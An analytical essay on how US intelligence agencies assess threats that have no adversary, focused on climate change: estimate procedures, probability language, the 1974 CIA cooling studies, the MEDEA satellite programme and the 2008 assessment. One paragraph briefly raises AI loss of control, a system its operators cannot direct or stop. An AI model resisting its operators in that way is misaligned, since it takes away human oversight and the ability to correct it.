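# US Intelligence Assessments of Climate Change and What They Show About Judging Threats Without an Adversary

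## How intelligence agencies judge threats, and what changes when nobody intends the harm

The United States intelligence community consists of 18 government bodies, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The Director of National Intelligence coordinates them. Most of their work concerns what foreign governments, armies and terrorist groups can do and intend to do. In 2008 and 2021, the agencies also issued joint judgments on climate change, a danger that nobody intends and whose science comes from outside the agencies. Politicians have argued about this work from the start, partly because they disagree about climate change and partly because some doubt that intelligence agencies should do it.

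### Who writes an estimate, and how

A National Intelligence Estimate is the agencies' most authoritative joint judgment on a question. Ford (1993), in *Estimative Intelligence*, traces the system for producing these estimates to two surprises: the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and the Korean War, in which American analysts gave no clear warning of the North Korean invasion or, a few months later, of the Chinese one. People who work in a system with that history fear missing an attack above all. Thomas Fingar, who became chairman of the National Intelligence Council in 2005 and oversaw the 2008 climate assessment, describes the effect in *Reducing Uncertainty* (2009) as a built-in tendency to overstate findings, both to get officials' attention and to protect the agencies from later charges that they gave no warning.

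The National Intelligence Council works under the Director of National Intelligence and drafts assessments on behalf of all the intelligence agencies. Its national intelligence officers are senior analysts and outside experts, each responsible for a region or a subject. *National Intelligence Council* (2008), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lets them call on any agency for analytical help.

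A senior civilian or military official can request an estimate, as can the chair of a congressional committee, the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* explains. The National Intelligence Council can also start one itself. The officer in charge writes the terms of reference, a paper that sets the questions, the drafters and the schedule, and sends it to the agencies for comment. One or more analysts, often on loan from the CIA, write a draft, which the National Intelligence Council criticises. Representatives of the agencies then go through the text together, line by line, and attach a confidence level to each key judgment (a headline conclusion meant for policymakers). The clandestine service checks that the draft does not rely on any source that is now in serious doubt. Finally, the heads of the agencies review the text as the National Intelligence Board, chaired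 by the Director of National Intelligence. The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), an estimate of Iran's nuclear programme whose published version opens by describing these steps, puts the whole process at several months or more.

That same Iran estimate took about a year. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, followed it from the decision to write it, in late 2006, to a near-final draft in June 2007. Then new intelligence arrived, and the team had to go back over everything it had. After several rounds of line-by-line coordination, each lasting days, the Board met on 27 November to consider a 140-page text with 1,500 source notes. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, by contrast, reached Congress four weeks after the request, and much of it was wrong.

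Agencies that disagree with an estimate can record their dissent in the text or in a footnote, but the conclusions stand as the Director's official position, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*. The same report includes criticism from insiders. John McLaughlin, then the second-ranking intelligence official, told the commission on the September 11 attacks that negotiation between agencies waters judgments down. A 2004 internal review of the work on Iraq found that estimates mostly compile what the agencies have already written and take in little informed opinion from outside. This may be tolerable for an estimate of a foreign missile programme, because the agencies hold much of the evidence, but it would severely weaken an estimate on a subject that outsiders know far better.

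The procedure is also not always followed once a judgment exists. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reported in November 2026 that intelligence sharing with Congress and between departments had slowed, and in some cases stopped for a time, during President Trump's second term. Its sources were eight current and former officials and people with knowledge of the matter.

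Two other kinds of document matter for climate. A National Intelligence Assessment also goes through the Council, but it covers subjects so distant, or so thinly covered by intelligence, that Fingar likens it to an extended think piece. It relies more on stated assumptions than on established fact. The 2008 climate document was an assessment of this kind, while the 2021 one was a full estimate. The other kind is the annual threat assessment, the Director's yearly statement to Congress. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) covers the "most direct, serious threats", mainly over the coming year. Because that horizon is so short, a slow danger can drop off the list even if no analyst has judged it harmless.

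### How likely, and how sure

Analysts have to convey both how probable an event is and how good their grounds are for thinking so. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the amended directive known as ICD 203, governs analysis in all the agencies and ties the words for probability to fixed ranges.

| Term | Permitted alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
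| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

A confidence level (high, moderate or low) describes how well a judgment is supported, based on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and how well the analysts understand the topic.

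The Iran estimate illustrates the difference between probability and confidence. The Council judged "with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some fissile material usable in a weapon. "Probably" meant that the chance was better than even. "Low confidence" meant that the information was doubtful or too fragmentary for a solid inference, so a single good report might have changed the odds considerably. A hurried reader could easily combine the two into "probably not", which is the opposite of what the analysts thought. ICD 203 now forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, so the Council would have to state them separately.

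That rule has not settled how likelihood and confidence relate. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper written around 2019, calls them "separate but not separable", because an analyst who has low confidence in the evidence cannot sensibly call an invasion almost certain. It also found that the agencies mostly use the same three confidence labels but disagree on the criteria for them. All put the quality of sources first, and some also consider the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Climate judgments are hard to rate on such a scale because the temperature record may be excellent while the link between a drought and a government's collapse rests on assumption, and a single label doesn't show which of the two it describes.

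### Capability, intent and the two kinds of unknown

Defence analysts commonly treat a threat as capability multiplied by intent. Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces the formula to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer, who wrote of "estimated" capability and "estimated" intent because he was describing how states perceive one another. Because the two factors are multiplied, there is no threat if either is zero. In Greenhough's reading, the Cold War threat ended because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell, even though the weapons remained.

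Capabilities and intentions need different evidence, and an analyst who knows only one can badly misjudge a threat. On 19 June 1950 the CIA issued a memorandum on North Korea's capabilities, which it judged sufficient to take Seoul. According to Ford, some junior analysts wanted to add a serious warning of invasion but lost the argument, and the memorandum did not address North Korea's intentions. North Korea invaded within days. In the Iran estimate, the Council assessed the two separately. It had high confidence that Iran could eventually build a bomb if it chose to, but admitted that it did not know whether Iran currently intended to. It also noted that a ten-year outlook suits capabilities better than intentions, which can change overnight, whereas enrichment plants take years to build.

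Analysts also distinguish between secrets and mysteries. A secret is a fact that somebody knows and hides. A mystery is a question that nobody can answer yet, because the answer depends on choices and events still to come. In Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, Gregory Treverton, who wrote the Iran case study, calls questions about secrets "puzzles". The number of Soviet missiles was a puzzle, because a well-placed spy or a good photograph could supply the figure. The date of the Soviet collapse was a mystery, according to a paper on the CIA's website (2011), and no spy could have discovered it. Analysts can still identify the factors that will decide a mystery and think through how they might combine. The paper credits a 1990 estimate with setting out four different scenarios for the Soviet Union's next year.

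Intent can be either. A ruler may be hiding a decision to attack, or may not have made one.

### Taking the adversary away

A non-adversary threat is a danger that no actor intends, though people may well cause it. Examples include a warming climate, a natural epidemic and an accident with a technology. *Threats without threateners?*, a RAND Corporation paper on climate change, water scarcity and pandemics, defines such threats as those where the harm comes mostly from individuals and states pursuing their own interests, with no wish to hurt anyone. Schoonover (2021), in *The Security Threat That Binds Us*, prefers the term "actorless" threats, and includes dangers that have actors somewhere in their history but none close to the harm. The term is slightly misleading for climate change, which billions of people contribute to without intending harm.

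Multiplying capability by intent doesn't work when nobody intends the harm, because the result is zero however high the water rises. Analysts need the risk management formula that Greenhough presents alongside it, which multiplies the probability of an event by its impact. Insurers think this way, and it requires analysts to understand rivers, crops and disease before they turn to governments.

When nobody intends the harm, there are also no plans to steal, so agents and intercepted calls can't reveal when the next decade's droughts will come. Analysts also don't have to worry that what they are studying is deceiving them. Many of the remaining gaps are things nobody has measured, rather than secrets or mysteries. For example, finding out how much water lies under a poor province may only require paying for a survey.

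Deterrence also depends on having an adversary. The National Intelligence Council inferred from Iran's 2003 halt to its nuclear weapons work that Tehran weighed costs and benefits, and that some mix of threats and inducements might prolong the halt. Officials could use that judgment to influence Iran, but they cannot deter climate change. They can only reduce its causes or prepare for the damage. Much of that is domestic policy, which intelligence estimates traditionally avoid. The Congressional Research Service notes that estimates deal with foreign developments and leave out detailed American plans. American emissions contribute to climate change, so analysts have to assess a threat whose causes lie partly outside their remit.

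Most of the evidence on climate change is also public, and most of the experts work outside the intelligence agencies. When members of Congress asked for a climate estimate, Fingar recalls, he told them that the Council knew nothing about climate science and that they should try the government's ocean and atmosphere agency or the National Academy of Sciences. Analysts in that position have to accept a body of outside science as given, called a scientific baseline, and assess only its consequences for security. This leaves them poorly placed to catch errors in the science. They also lose their usual advantage of knowing things that outsiders don't. The Congressional Research Service considers estimates most valuable where collection is sensitive or outsiders know little. It doubts that estimates on broad subjects are better than the work of leading academics, who have to defend their conclusions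 publicly.

The agencies' priorities also favour threats that come from an actor. Fingar describes a grid of roughly 280 international actors and 32 topics that officials use to decide what to collect and analyse. A danger with no actor behind it has no row of its own, so officials have to list it under the countries it harms.

### Where intent comes back

The best argument for involving intelligence agencies in climate change is that governments respond to its effects deliberately. *Threats Without Threateners?*, a RAND paper (Srinivasan, Nemeth and Treverton, 2012), describes the effects on American security as important but mostly indirect, because they arrive through what happens to other countries, especially poor ones. Nobody plans a failed harvest, but a government may respond to one by banning grain exports, closing a border or damming a shared river, and it may have good reason to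 conceal that decision beforehand. Analysts can then assess that government's capability and intent, as they would for a conventional threat.

Rovner (2021), in *Think Small*, argues that intelligence agencies should answer narrow questions about climate change and epidemics and leave broad surveys to others. Climate scientists supply nearly all of what anyone knows about the climate, he argues, and agencies that rewrite public research waste policymakers' time and invite politicians to use the result as a weapon. But agencies could help an American negotiator by finding out what Xi Jinping privately thinks of a climate proposal and who in Beijing is advising against it. They could also investigate what a state may hide about an epidemic, such as where the outbreak began or how many of its soldiers are sick.

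He is surely right about where secret collection is useful. The proposal is weaker on the step in between, from physical damage to political reaction. Before agencies can know which governments' private thinking is worth collecting, somebody has to work out which governments a drought would strain most. That takes both the open science and classified reporting on those governments, which university researchers seldom see. Whether intelligence analysts can do this middle step well is a separate question. The climate documents of 2008 and 2021 provide evidence on it, because readers can examine what the agencies added to the science they used and whether their judgments have held up.

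The same question now arises for advanced artificial intelligence, which has its own heading in ODNI's 2026 threat assessment. Some of the threats are conventional. A hostile state that uses AI to attack a power grid has a capability and an intent, and the agencies know how to look for both. But a serious accident could happen without an adversary, and so could loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. As with climate change, the agencies would have to get most of the science on these dangers from outside, and foreign governments would respond to them deliberately and partly in secret. How much of the climate experience applies depends on whether the science of AI is settled enough for the agencies to rely on, and on whether a system that resists its operators counts as an adversary.

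## Climate and environment in US intelligence before 2007

American intelligence agencies first took an interest in climate because of Soviet grain. A bad harvest could cause unrest in the Soviet Union or force Moscow to buy food abroad, which could disturb markets elsewhere. David (2024) shows from declassified records that estimating the harvest was a conventional intelligence problem. Soviet officials had an incentive to inflate production figures, and they kept grain reserves and transport losses secret. From the early 1950s the CIA made its own estimates from weather data, sown acreage and reports from the few Westerners who saw Soviet farms.

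In 1972 the Soviet harvest was poor, and world food production fell for the first time in twenty years, according to a State Department food policy paper (1974). David finds signs that CIA analysts had largely foreseen the Soviet downturn, but policymakers did not get adequate warning. American food prices rose, and the Nixon administration drew severe criticism. The CIA then turned to satellites. In trials over American fields with known yields, it had already found that colour film was best for judging crop vigour, and several reconnaissance satellites now carried small amounts of it. From about 1974 the agency also regularly used images from Landsat, NASA's civilian Earth observation satellite, which recorded infrared light and so helped analysts judge crop health and soil moisture.

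These images could show how the current year's wheat was growing, but not whether 1972 was one bad year or the start of a lasting change in the climate. No Soviet official knew that either. In *Additional Comments on Perspectives for Intelligence, 1975-1980* (July 1974), the CIA's research planners recommended paying more attention to world food supplies. A month later the CIA had two studies on the climate question.

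### The two studies of August 1974

The CIA's Office of Political Research wrote *Potential Implications of Trends in World Population, Food Production, and Climate* (1974), which is mostly about population and food. The analysts expected demand for food to grow by at least 2.3 per cent a year. Grain stocks were then too low to cover a major crop failure, and the United States supplied nearly three quarters of the world's net grain exports. The analysts thought that even with normal weather, many poor countries would face shortages and some would face famine.

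The analysts wrote in their key judgments that the consequences would be considerably greater if the climatologists who believed in a cooling trend proved to be right. Their introduction is less careful and describes a growing consensus among leading climatologists that the world was cooling. As evidence they cited a growing area of Arctic ice, an English growing season at least a week shorter than in the 1940s, and Iceland's temperatures, which they took as a guide to the whole Northern Hemisphere. They also cited the British climatologist Hubert Lamb, who had found that 22 of 27 forecasting methods predicted cooling for the rest of the century.

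If the cooling lasted for decades, the analysts expected shorter growing seasons in Canada, the Soviet Union and northern China, and more frequent monsoon failures in Asia and Africa. American farmers would escape most of the damage, and in bad years Washington would hold "virtual life and death power" over hungry countries. In the worst case, the analysts foresaw mass migration backed by force, thought nuclear blackmail conceivable, and worried somebody might try to melt the Arctic ice cap. They admitted that all this was highly speculative and noted that the study was not an official CIA position. A footnote records an objection from the Office of Economic Research, which housed the agency's agronomists and thought too little was known about climate change to justify discussing its effects on food.

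The second study, *A Study of Climatological Research as it Pertains to Intelligence Problems*, had no such reserve, at least in its opening. The copy on The Black Vault begins by stating that the West's leading climatologists "have confirmed" a harmful change in the global climate. It then gives a University of Wisconsin forecast that the climate was returning to that of 1600 to 1850, which the study describes as an era of drought, famine and political unrest. The study's first sentence more or less assumes that the CIA could depend on climatology to project the future accurately, although this was one of the two questions the study set out to answer.

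### Whose climatology

The Wisconsin forecasts came from Reid Bryson, whose theory takes up an annex of the first study. Bryson treated the atmosphere as a heat engine that runs on differences in temperature between the equator and the poles and between the ground and the upper air. Dust from volcanoes and human activity blocks sunlight and cools the poles more than the tropics, while carbon dioxide warms the ground but not the upper air, so both differences grow. Bryson argued that these changes together push the subtropical belts of high pressure towards the equator and keep the monsoon rains from reaching as far north as before. This was his explanation for the drought in the Sahel, on the southern edge of the Sahara.

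The CIA's study already included the greenhouse effect. Bryson thought that carbon dioxide had merely slowed a cooling caused by dust, and he expected the cooling to continue unless volcanic activity declined. Observations showed that the Northern Hemisphere had cooled since about 1940, but Bryson's forecast that it would keep cooling for decades depended on his view that dust had a stronger effect than carbon dioxide.

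According to Naylor, in *Reid Bryson*, many meteorologists thought Bryson was wrong, and the National Center for Atmospheric Research went to the press to counter his claims. He had published his explanation of the Sahel drought in a report from his own institute, bypassing peer review. But he had good connections in Washington. In October 1973 he testified to a Senate hearing whose co-chair, the former vice president Hubert Humphrey, was visibly moved. Lamb was hardly an independent second opinion, since he and Bryson published together in 1974 and met that May in Bonn with other climatologists, who declared major crop failures within a decade nearly certain. Intelligence analysts should have checked whether the two men's views were independent, as they would check whether two reports of a missile came from the same agent.

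A more cautious scientific view was available soon afterwards. The US National Academy of Sciences, quoted by the Government of Canada (1977), wrote that scientists had "relatively little knowledge of the major processes of climatic change". An intelligence agency could have reported that uncertainty as its main finding, which would have been more accurate than a forecast of famine, though less striking.

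The CIA made its climate work public in 1976, and the press reported its figures more faithfully than its qualifications. An Australian newspaper report, later reprinted in Quadrant, said that India would have a major drought every four years and that 150 million people might starve. That autumn the National Defense University, with the Department of Agriculture and the government's ocean and atmosphere agency, began a different kind of study. Johnson (1983) explains in *The World Grain Economy and Climate Change to the Year 2000* that the researchers surveyed a panel of climatologists and turned their answers into probabilities for five scenarios. Large cooling and large warming each got 10 per cent, moderate cooling and moderate warming 25 per cent each, and little change 30 per cent. A second panel estimated the effects on crops, and economists ran the results through a model of world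 agriculture. In the model, moderate change in either direction altered world grain production by less than 0.2 per cent.

The panel did not foresee which way the climate would go, but its answers gave officials a fair picture of how divided the experts were, which the CIA's analysts had not given them. Some scientists refused to take part because they thought such probabilities were unscientific or open to misuse. The study also looked ahead only to 2000, before the period for which people were starting to worry about carbon dioxide.

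CIA analysts later changed their minds. In a secret 1985 report on Soviet food, quoted in *Environmental security intelligence* (2021), they expected temperatures in the grain region to keep rising because of carbon dioxide. The 1974 studies were still being used in political arguments decades later. In *The CIA's 'global cooling' files*, Morabito (2009) used the second study to suggest that warnings of warming repeated an old scare. He said the study had never been public before, although he had found it through a 1976 newspaper article and read it on microfiche in the British Library. *Environmental security intelligence* makes the opposite mistake by summarising the first study as a forecast of abnormal weather and crop shortages, without mentioning that the analysts were worried about cold. Cooling was central to the climate scenarios in both studies, even though the first presented it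 only as a possibility.

### MEDEA opens the archive

For the next programme, the CIA gave environmental scientists access to its data and let them judge what was useful. President Carter had asked the CIA in 1978 to look into declassifying satellite photographs, but the agency decided against it. In 1990 Senator Al Gore asked again. According to *The MEDEA Program*, by James Baker and Linda Zall, CIA director Robert Gates was looking for new work for the agencies after the Cold War and replied in January 1992 that intelligence might play a greater part. That October the CIA set up an Environmental Task Force of about 70 scientists and gave them high-level security clearances. Zall was the CIA officer in charge of the review and Baker was one of the founding scientists, so they knew the programme well but also had a stake in it.

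In late 1993 Gore, by then vice president, arranged for the task force to become permanent, and it took the name MEDEA. The name refers to Jason's wife in Greek myth, because another group of scientists who advise the government is called JASON, and is not an acronym. In February 1995 President Clinton ordered the release of more than 800,000 images that spy satellites had taken between 1960 and 1972.

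Baker and Zall date MEDEA's closure to 2001 in one passage and 2000 in another. The later date is more likely, because the group was still issuing a report for the incoming administration of George W. Bush in December 2000. After the closure, its scientists assumed the satellites had stopped photographing their Arctic sites. Norbert Untersteiner, a polar scientist, later discovered that nobody had cancelled the instructions and the satellites had kept collecting images for eight years, producing thousands of them.

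The group reconvened in 2008 with the help of Senator Dianne Feinstein. Some sources give the date as 2010, probably from a New York Times report of January 2010, but one of the revived group's panels had already met in August 2009. The group now had 45 scientists under Ralph Cicerone, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, and paid more attention to national security than before. It lasted until 2015, and for part of that time the CIA also ran its own climate centre.

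### What spy satellites and submarines could add

Released photographs from the classified archive extended scientists' record back twelve years before Landsat began in 1972, and a 1962 image of the Aral Sea made its later shrinkage easy to see. Military sensors had also measured places that civilians could hardly reach. American submarines had used sonar to record the thickness of Arctic ice from below. Researchers combined the declassified readings with data from a civilian satellite and found that average ice thickness over about 38 per cent of the Arctic Ocean fell from 3.64 metres in 1980 to 1.89 metres in 2008. At MEDEA's request, the navy also released in full a satellite's measurements of the sea surface, which made possible the first detailed digital map of the ocean floor.

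The photographs were also detailed enough to show that the edges of fast-moving ice streams in West Antarctica shifted over time, which many experts had doubted. The satellites could follow a single ice floe through a summer, guided by a GPS buoy, as pools of meltwater formed on it. Infrared satellites built to spot missile launches improved estimates of the number and extent of wildfires by about 20 per cent over civilian systems.

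But the agencies had aimed their cameras at military targets, and much of the archive was no use for studying the environment. The oceanographer Walter Munk told Zall that if she wanted his opinion he needed to see pictures of the ocean. The agencies agreed to take about 1,800 new images of forests, glaciers, sea ice and similar subjects, and later to photograph some 500 fixed sites repeatedly. Climate scientists need the same measurement for decades, which was unusual work for agencies that mostly collect intelligence for short-term use.

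Secrecy also made the results harder to check. The agencies reduced images to a resolution of one metre before releasing them, and early MEDEA scientists had trouble with leading journals because they couldn't show reviewers the classified data behind their papers. The sensors couldn't do everything policymakers wanted, either. A National Academy study that MEDEA supported found in 2010 that existing methods were not accurate enough to verify what countries reported about their greenhouse gas emissions, though it set out investments that might make them accurate enough.

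An image of thinning ice records what has already happened. It can improve a climate model, but analysts still have to work out what a government will do when its rivers run low, and MEDEA's satellites were little help with that. The intelligence satellites' advantage in observation has also shrunk, since civilian and commercial satellites now supply much of the data that scientists once had to request from the agencies.

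### The infectious disease estimate of 2000

While MEDEA was still running, the National Intelligence Council assessed infectious disease, another threat without an adversary. In January 2000 it issued *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States* (Noah and Fidas 2000), an unclassified version of a National Intelligence Estimate. Don Noah of the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center and George Fidas of the Council drafted the estimate. The Council held a conference on the subject with the State Department's intelligence bureau, and prominent epidemiologists inside and outside the government reviewed the text.

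The drafters first examined the deadliest diseases by region, developed alternative scenarios for how these might spread, and assessed how well countries could cope, as Citizendium's *U.S. intelligence and global health* describes. They then considered the social, economic and political effects, and from these the threat to Americans at home, to troops overseas and to regions that mattered to the United States. An analyst can follow these steps without knowing an enemy's intentions.

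The Wilson Center's *National Intelligence Estimate* attributed between a quarter and a third of all deaths worldwide to infectious diseases, and listed human behaviour, such as travel and the misuse of antibiotics, among the causes, along with mutation. The Wilson Quarterly's notice of the estimate reported that annual deaths from these diseases in the United States had nearly doubled since 1980, to some 170,000. The main judgment, which the State Department's *Infectious Diseases* later put at the top of the page, was that new and returning diseases "will complicate US and global security over the next 20 years". They would also worsen political instability in key countries. The twenty years ended in January 2020, as Covid-19 was beginning to spread. The Council attached no probability to the security forecast, which was so broad that few possible futures would have contradicted it.

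Officials took the subject seriously. The Washington Post reported on 29 April that the Clinton administration had formally determined that HIV/AIDS was a threat to national security, according to a posting that circulated the National Intelligence Council's estimate that spring. The timing doesn't prove that the estimate caused the decision. In January 2001 David Gordon, the national intelligence officer responsible for the estimate, was still making the case to the heads of American missions in Africa. *AIDS May Be Most Serious Health Threat in Recorded History* (International Information Programs, 2001) reproduces his remarks, in which he told them that AIDS had become the leading cause of death on the continent.

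The armed forces already employed medical intelligence specialists because disease threatens troops, so the Council could have one of them draft the estimate. It would not have this advantage when Congress asked about climate.

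## The 2008 assessment: how it was made and what it said

In June 2008 the intelligence agencies, then numbering 16, finished their first joint judgment on climate change, a National Intelligence Assessment of its implications for American security up to 2030. The assessment was 58 pages long, according to State of the Planet's *Climate Change May Challenge National Security, Classified Report Warns* (2008). The agencies classified it, but Fingar (2008), in *National Intelligence Assessment on the National Security Implications of Global Climate Change*, described its method and conclusions to two House committees on 25 June. He later said that his public statement included the substance of the assessment except for the names of the countries least able to cope. Because outside researchers had to rely on the statement, the National Academies' *Climate Change as a National Security Concern*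 refers readers to it.

### A refusal becomes an assignment

Fingar has given two accounts of how the work began. In his 2008 statement, he said the Council started the assessment after a 2006 review of the agencies' priorities, because climate change had become an important global issue and the time seemed right for a joint product. In his Stanford lecture the following year, he gave Congress the main role. He said members began pressing for an estimate in late 2006 and early 2007, when Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* had made the subject prominent, and told him they wanted an objective view from people they trusted. Fingar, who had worked since 2005 to restore confidence in estimates, took this partly as a compliment, but he suspected that many Democrats also wanted to use the estimate against the administration.

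In the lecture, Fingar compressed several of these conversations into one exchange, which he called invented but accurate. He tells the member, "We don't do climate change." She says she trusts the Council anyway, asks whether it analyses geopolitical developments, which it does, and tells him to write an estimate on the geopolitics of climate change. "She had me," Fingar said. The Council could not predict the climate, but it had some standing to judge how governments and populations would fare if the scientists were right.

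The hearing transcript, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Security Implications of Global Climate Change* (2010), documents part of this. In April 2007 a panel of 11 retired generals and admirals, working with the Center for Naval Analyses, recommended that the agencies take up the subject. Anna Eshoo, who chaired a House intelligence subcommittee, then asked the Director of National Intelligence, Mike McConnell, for an estimate. He replied that it would be "entirely appropriate" for the Council to prepare one. The House also put the requirement into its intelligence authorisation bill. Fingar said in his lecture that Congress ordered the study, and he told members at the 2008 hearing that they had asked for it. His written statement mentions only draft legislation, which led the Council to upgrade its project to a National Intelligence Assessment. The two accounts are compatible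 if the Council had already begun a more modest project.

### Borrowing the science

Fingar said the Council first decided how to say something meaningful without misconstruing the science or straying too far into politics. It asked the Joint Global Change Research Institute, run by the University of Maryland and an Energy Department laboratory, to write a summary of the science. The institute used the Fourth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, and added peer-reviewed work published since. The government's own climate research programme commented on the summary.

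The analysts relied mainly on a mid-range projection. They expected the world to warm by about half a degree Celsius over the next two decades and the sea to rise by no more than 75 millimetres. They accepted these projections without evaluating the science, the causes of the change or its likely extent.

Mathew Burrows, the Council's counselor and a leading figure in the drafting, told the committees that the Council chose the IPCC report because other scientists had reviewed it and the US government had accepted it. That made the report hard for the administration to disown. It was also a much broader scientific basis than the CIA used in 1974, when its analysts relied on Reid Bryson and Hubert Lamb, two climatologists who worked together. But the whole assessment depended on the report. When a Republican member asked how the assessment would change if the projections proved wrong, Fingar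 said he could not tell, and added, "If that is wrong, then what follows is wrong."

Using the middle of the range for emissions did little harm, because the IPCC's emissions scenarios hardly diverge in the first 20 to 25 years. But emissions are only one source of uncertainty, and a mid-range projection leaves out unlikely but severe outcomes. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, the Energy Department's intelligence chief, said the assessment did mention tipping points that might greatly change its conclusions. Its main judgments still rested on the middle case, an odd choice for agencies that normally worry most about missing an attack. Kent Hughes Butts, an Army War College professor, had reviewed drafts of the assessment and thought well of it. In *Testimony of Dr. Kent Hughes Butts* (2008), he urged climate planners to prepare as soldiers learn to, for what a threat can do as well as for what it will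 most likely do.

### From the globe to sixty countries

Most of the IPCC's material described the world as a whole, so it was of little use for assessing a single country such as Yemen. The Council therefore commissioned studies from the Joint Global Change Research Institute and Columbia University's Center for International Earth Science Information Network. Both teams looked at water scarcity, exposure to sea-level rise and general vulnerability in about 60 countries. The Council left out highly developed countries because it assumed they could cope until 2030.

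Levy, Anderson and colleagues (2008), in *Assessment of Select Climate Change Impacts on U.S. National Security*, published the Columbia team's method. For general vulnerability they used a simple ratio:

vulnerability = projected temperature change ÷ adaptive capacity

Adaptive capacity is a score built from social and economic figures such as literacy and the share of dependants in the population, with the world average set at 1. If two countries each warm by one degree, the one with half the average capacity gets a vulnerability score of 2 and the one with twice the average gets 0.5. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how researchers measure capacity. Kenya ranked among the most vulnerable countries in an earlier version of the study, but not after the team adopted new capacity scores.

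The temperature figures were higher than "mid-range projection" suggests. The team's software offered only 1.5 and 5.5 degrees as values for climate sensitivity, the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's likely range was 2 to 4.5 degrees. Levy and colleagues chose 5.5 and argued that this was acceptable because they were trying to identify the countries at relatively high risk, not to predict temperatures. That is a fair defence of the ranking, but the temperature figures would be a poor basis for judging how severely any one country would be affected.

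For water, the team combined a model of rainfall and rivers with population projections. People with less than 1,700 cubic metres each a year count as living under water stress, and below 500 cubic metres the supply cannot meet their needs. The researchers ran the model to 2030 with only the climate changing, then with only the population growing, and then with both changing. This was the most careful part of the exercise because it separated shortages caused by a drier climate from those caused by population growth.

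For sea-level rise, they counted the people living on coastal land below seven heights, from 1 to 12 metres. Even the lowest height is about 13 times the rise the analysts expected by 2030. The counts therefore show how many people live close enough to the water to suffer from storms and surges, but are little help in estimating how many would have been flooded out by 2030. They are also rough, because the population and elevation maps matched so poorly in places that some coastal residents appeared to live in the ocean.

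The researchers then marked countries that already looked unstable, using three signs: wars in neighbouring countries, a record of political crises over the previous 15 years, and a low World Bank score for government effectiveness. A country with at least two of these counted as having multiple risk factors. About 74 per cent of the Dutch population lives within 10 metres of sea level, but the Netherlands did not rank as a high risk because it has a strong government and a large economy.

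This gave the Council comparable figures for far more countries than its own analysts could have covered. But the researchers picked water, sea level and temperature because data and published methods existed for them, and said these were only some of the effects that might matter. They also warned that their tables were a way of organising information, not a prediction of where trouble would occur. The team assumed, without testing it, that climate stress makes an unstable country more dangerous. Marc Levy told State of the Planet that scientists could not yet say definitively whether climate change would make crises like the one in Darfur more common.

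### Judging who could cope

The Council and the Naval Postgraduate School next brought together specialists on each country and region and asked them how well governments and societies would handle the projected effects. Fingar called this "obviously a subjective exercise". The Council combined the specialists' answers into what he described as a rough matrix of vulnerability.

The matrix is secret, but some of the experts' thinking is public because their workshop papers grew into a book, Moran's *Climate Change and National Security*, which profiles 42 countries and regions up to 2030. Marien (2013) summarises the profiles chapter by chapter in a work of the same title. On Pakistan, for example, the contributor expected climate change to add to the country's fragility but thought that other political, economic and military factors would almost certainly matter far more to its survival.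 On Russia, the contributor saw possible gains in farming, heating costs and access to oil and gas, and thought the main danger was a climate-driven conflict with China.

Specialists can consider factors that no index captures, such as whether a ministry works or whether a ruling party would share power in a famine. But another panel might have scored the same countries differently, and readers have no way to check whether it would have.

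The Council used no secret intelligence at this stage, though it might have helped. Fingar told the committees that clandestine collection is not very useful on climate change: "We can't steal Mother Nature's intentions." He admitted that he was being a little facetious. Gjelten's *U.S. Report Links Climate Change to Security*, which NPR ran that day, reported that Fingar considered the subject unusual for agencies accustomed to tracking other governments. Clandestine collection can, however, uncover other governments' plans for dealing with climate change. When a member asked whether the agencies had tried to find out about such plans, Fingar said they had not. Butts thought that a government's capacity to adapt would be hard to discern and was a proper subject for intelligence research. The agencies' contribution in 2008 was the judgment of experienced analysts who knew the countries and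 the American interests at stake in them.

### What counts as a security effect, and why 2030

The Council needed a rule for deciding when an effect of climate change abroad, such as a drought, was also an American security problem, and Fingar set out that rule in his statement. The analysts asked whether the effect would directly touch the American homeland, an economic partner or an ally, and whether it might cause a humanitarian disaster that would consume American resources. Then they asked whether it would weaken or strengthen one of four elements of national power (geopolitical, military, economic or social cohesion), and whether the change would be significant, even if temporary.

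The rule required the analysts to explain how each effect would reach the United States. It also let them record benefits, which threat assessments tend to neglect. But it was very broad, as Fingar acknowledged. Even a temporary effect on an economic partner could qualify, so the word "significant" was almost the only limit on what counted, and he gave no measure for it.

The Council chose 2030 because physical effects could appear by then and analysts could still say something about politics that far ahead. Fingar said any later date would require too many assumptions about economies, governments and social cohesion. Scientists also seemed to agree that nothing anyone did could alter the effects before 2030, so the analysts could treat those effects as given and stay out of the argument about cutting emissions.

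By focusing on the years to 2030, the analysts assessed the mildest part of the problem. They expected little damage to world economic growth by then, with one model giving a loss of 0.3 per cent of output a year. If the world warmed by 2 to 3 degrees, which many scientists thought could begin as early as mid-century, even conservative estimates put the cost at up to 3 per cent. The statement looks briefly past 2030 because the analysts thought that fear of what might come later in the century would influence governments well before then. Much of the research they used did not focus on 2030, so many of their regional figures are for 2020 or 2025.

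### What the analysts concluded

The agencies judged that climate change would have "wide-ranging implications" for American security over the next 20 years, and that the most important effects would be indirect. The United States was better equipped than most countries to adapt, and might even gain a little at first from larger harvests, depending on how much extra carbon dioxide helps crops grow. The analysts expected North American cereal yields to rise by 5 to 20 per cent with that help, and to do anything from falling 2.5 per cent to rising 10 per cent without it. They weighed these possible gains against the cost of thawing ground in Alaska, water shortages in the Southwest, and storm surges that threatened military bases, refineries and two dozen nuclear facilities on the coasts.

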